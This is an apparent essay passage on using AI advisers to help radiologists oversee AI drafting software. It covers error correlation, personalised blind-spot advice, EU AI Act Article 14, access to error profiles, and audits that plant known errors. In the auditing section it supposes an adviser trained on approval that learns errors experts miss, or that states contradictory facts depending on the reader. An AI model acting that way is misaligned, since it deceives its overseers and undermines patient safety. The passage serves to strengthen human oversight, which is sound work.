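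Separation removes the incentive, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Suppose the radiologist misses 20% of the software's errors without an adviser. With one, she misses 5% of the errors it warns her about, but 30% of the others, because she searches less carefully when no warning appears. If the adviser warns her about 70% of the errors, she misses 12.5% overall. If it learned from the same reports as the drafting software and warns her about only 20% of them, she misses 25%, which is more than she would miss without it. With these figures, the adviser helps only if it catches more than 40% of the errors.

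Buying the models from two companies wouldn't guarantee this, because both companies might have used the same public collection of X-rays. A hospital would have to test the adviser on errors the drafting software had made.

### Pointing to the overseer's blind spots

An adviser with information about what an overseer tends to miss could also help her check the system better. For the radiologist in the table above, suppose the adviser directs her to the edge of the lung whenever she has found a rib fracture, and this cuts her misses in that blind spot from 70% to 20%. The number of undetected errors falls from 24 to 14 when the software's errors lie mostly elsewhere, and from 72 to 22 when they lie mostly in her blind spot. Personalised advice would then help most in the second case, which is the one the oversight argument warns about.

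The adviser doesn't have to be very reliable on findings she often misjudges. Suppose it sometimes calls the line at the edge of the lung a skin fold, and she then misses 90% of the errors. She would still do no worse than her unaided miss rate of 70% unless the adviser made this mistake on more than 71% of the errors. The margin is much smaller for findings she is good at. If good advice cut her misses from 10% to 5% and bad advice raised them to 40%, she would do better alone if the adviser misled her on more than one error in seven.

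This is a good reason to fit an adviser to an overseer, provided that its training rewards detecting errors. The evidence for this is indirect. Li and Yin's helpful explanations improved decisions, but the explanations were not personalised and the people deciding were not experts. Wolczynski and colleagues' advisers, which targeted an expert's weaknesses, worked with simulated experts who were not overseeing another AI system.

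### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, a provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits and to detect anomalies. These people must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

The article mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers can "remain aware" of this tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for a human decision. Because the wording includes information, it covers guidance as well as recommendations.

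Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since planted errors affected the diagnoses of even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 sets no limit on the share of errors an overseer may miss. A hospital could train its radiologists, warn them about automation bias and let them override every note, and undetected errors could still rise from 2% to 6%.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. A second reader could also help a hospital, especially if that reader works without the adviser. If the first reader misses 60% of the errors and the second independently misses 20%, both miss only 12%, which reduces undetected errors from 6% of films to 1.2%.

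The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. *EU AI Omnibus*, a summary written before the law's adoption, puts systems for evaluating employees under the 2027 date and medical devices under the 2028 date. A radiologist's adviser would therefore probably fall under the 2028 date, but a hospital that used the adviser's error profiles to appraise staff might have to comply in 2027.

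### Who may see an error profile

An error profile that helps an adviser protect patients could also help someone exploit the expert. Li and Yin stress the need to secure records of people's interactions with AI, because others could use them to model those people's behaviour. The adviser needs the profile, but the software vendor may not need to know which expert it describes.

The employer's access to the monitoring data is harder to settle. Mitchell and colleagues call the monitoring of overseers a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could use the data to judge performance. A radiologist who expects this might write "possible pneumothorax" on every doubtful film to lower her recorded miss rate, and the adviser would then learn from misleading data. But a hospital can't ignore evidence that one of its doctors misses most cases of a dangerous condition. A reasonable compromise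 is to give managers only group figures unless an individual's miss rate exceeds a limit agreed in advance.

The expert herself should be able to see her profile. EU data-protection law generally gives people the right to see personal data about themselves and to correct it if it's inaccurate. These rights are more useful when the profile is written text, or a table of error rates linked to the films behind them, than when it is a vector of numbers.

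She may well have grounds to contest her 70% miss rate. It comes from only 20 films, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The reference diagnoses may also be wrong. If a review found that three of her 14 recorded misses were on films with no pneumothorax, her rate would be 11 out of 17, or 65%, and the adviser should still direct her to the lung. A reader who doesn't know her original answers should do the review. She shouldn't be able to delete a miss simply because she disagrees with it, since the errors in a blind spot look right to her.

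### Auditing advice that differs from person to person

Radiologists with personal advisers expect their advisers' notes to differ, so even if they compare them, they may mistake a strange note for personalisation. An auditor can't reconstruct what happened from the film alone, so the hospital has to store each note with the film, the version of the adviser and the radiologist's profile as it stood that day.

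The auditor can then run the adviser on the same film with different people's profiles. The notes may differ in emphasis, but they shouldn't contradict each other about what the film shows. If one radiologist's note describes a line as a skin fold and her colleague's describes it as the edge of a collapsed lung, the profile has changed what the adviser reports as fact. The auditor should also check that any finding missing from a radiologist's note is one she reliably catches without help.

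Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in a system's output to test whether people still catch them, which comparing texts doesn't show. An auditor could show a radiologist the same false statement about comparable archived films, worded by her own adviser for some films and by a colleague's adviser for others. If she misses more errors when her own adviser words them, personalisation has weakened her oversight.

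A rise from 20% to 60% would be twice its standard error after about ten films of each kind. A rise from 20% to 25% would need about 560 of each to reach the same threshold, which is too many for one radiologist but only about 11 of each kind per person in a department of fifty. A test of that size could therefore reveal a severe problem in one radiologist or a slight one across the department.

Planted errors test only whether experts catch the kinds of mistake the auditor has thought of, and an adviser trained on approval might have learned to make others. Auditors would do better to copy real errors found by second readers who checked a random sample of films without the adviser. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such measures are subject to Goodhart's law. If a hospital ranked its radiologists by how many planted errors they caught, some would learn to recognise the planted ones.
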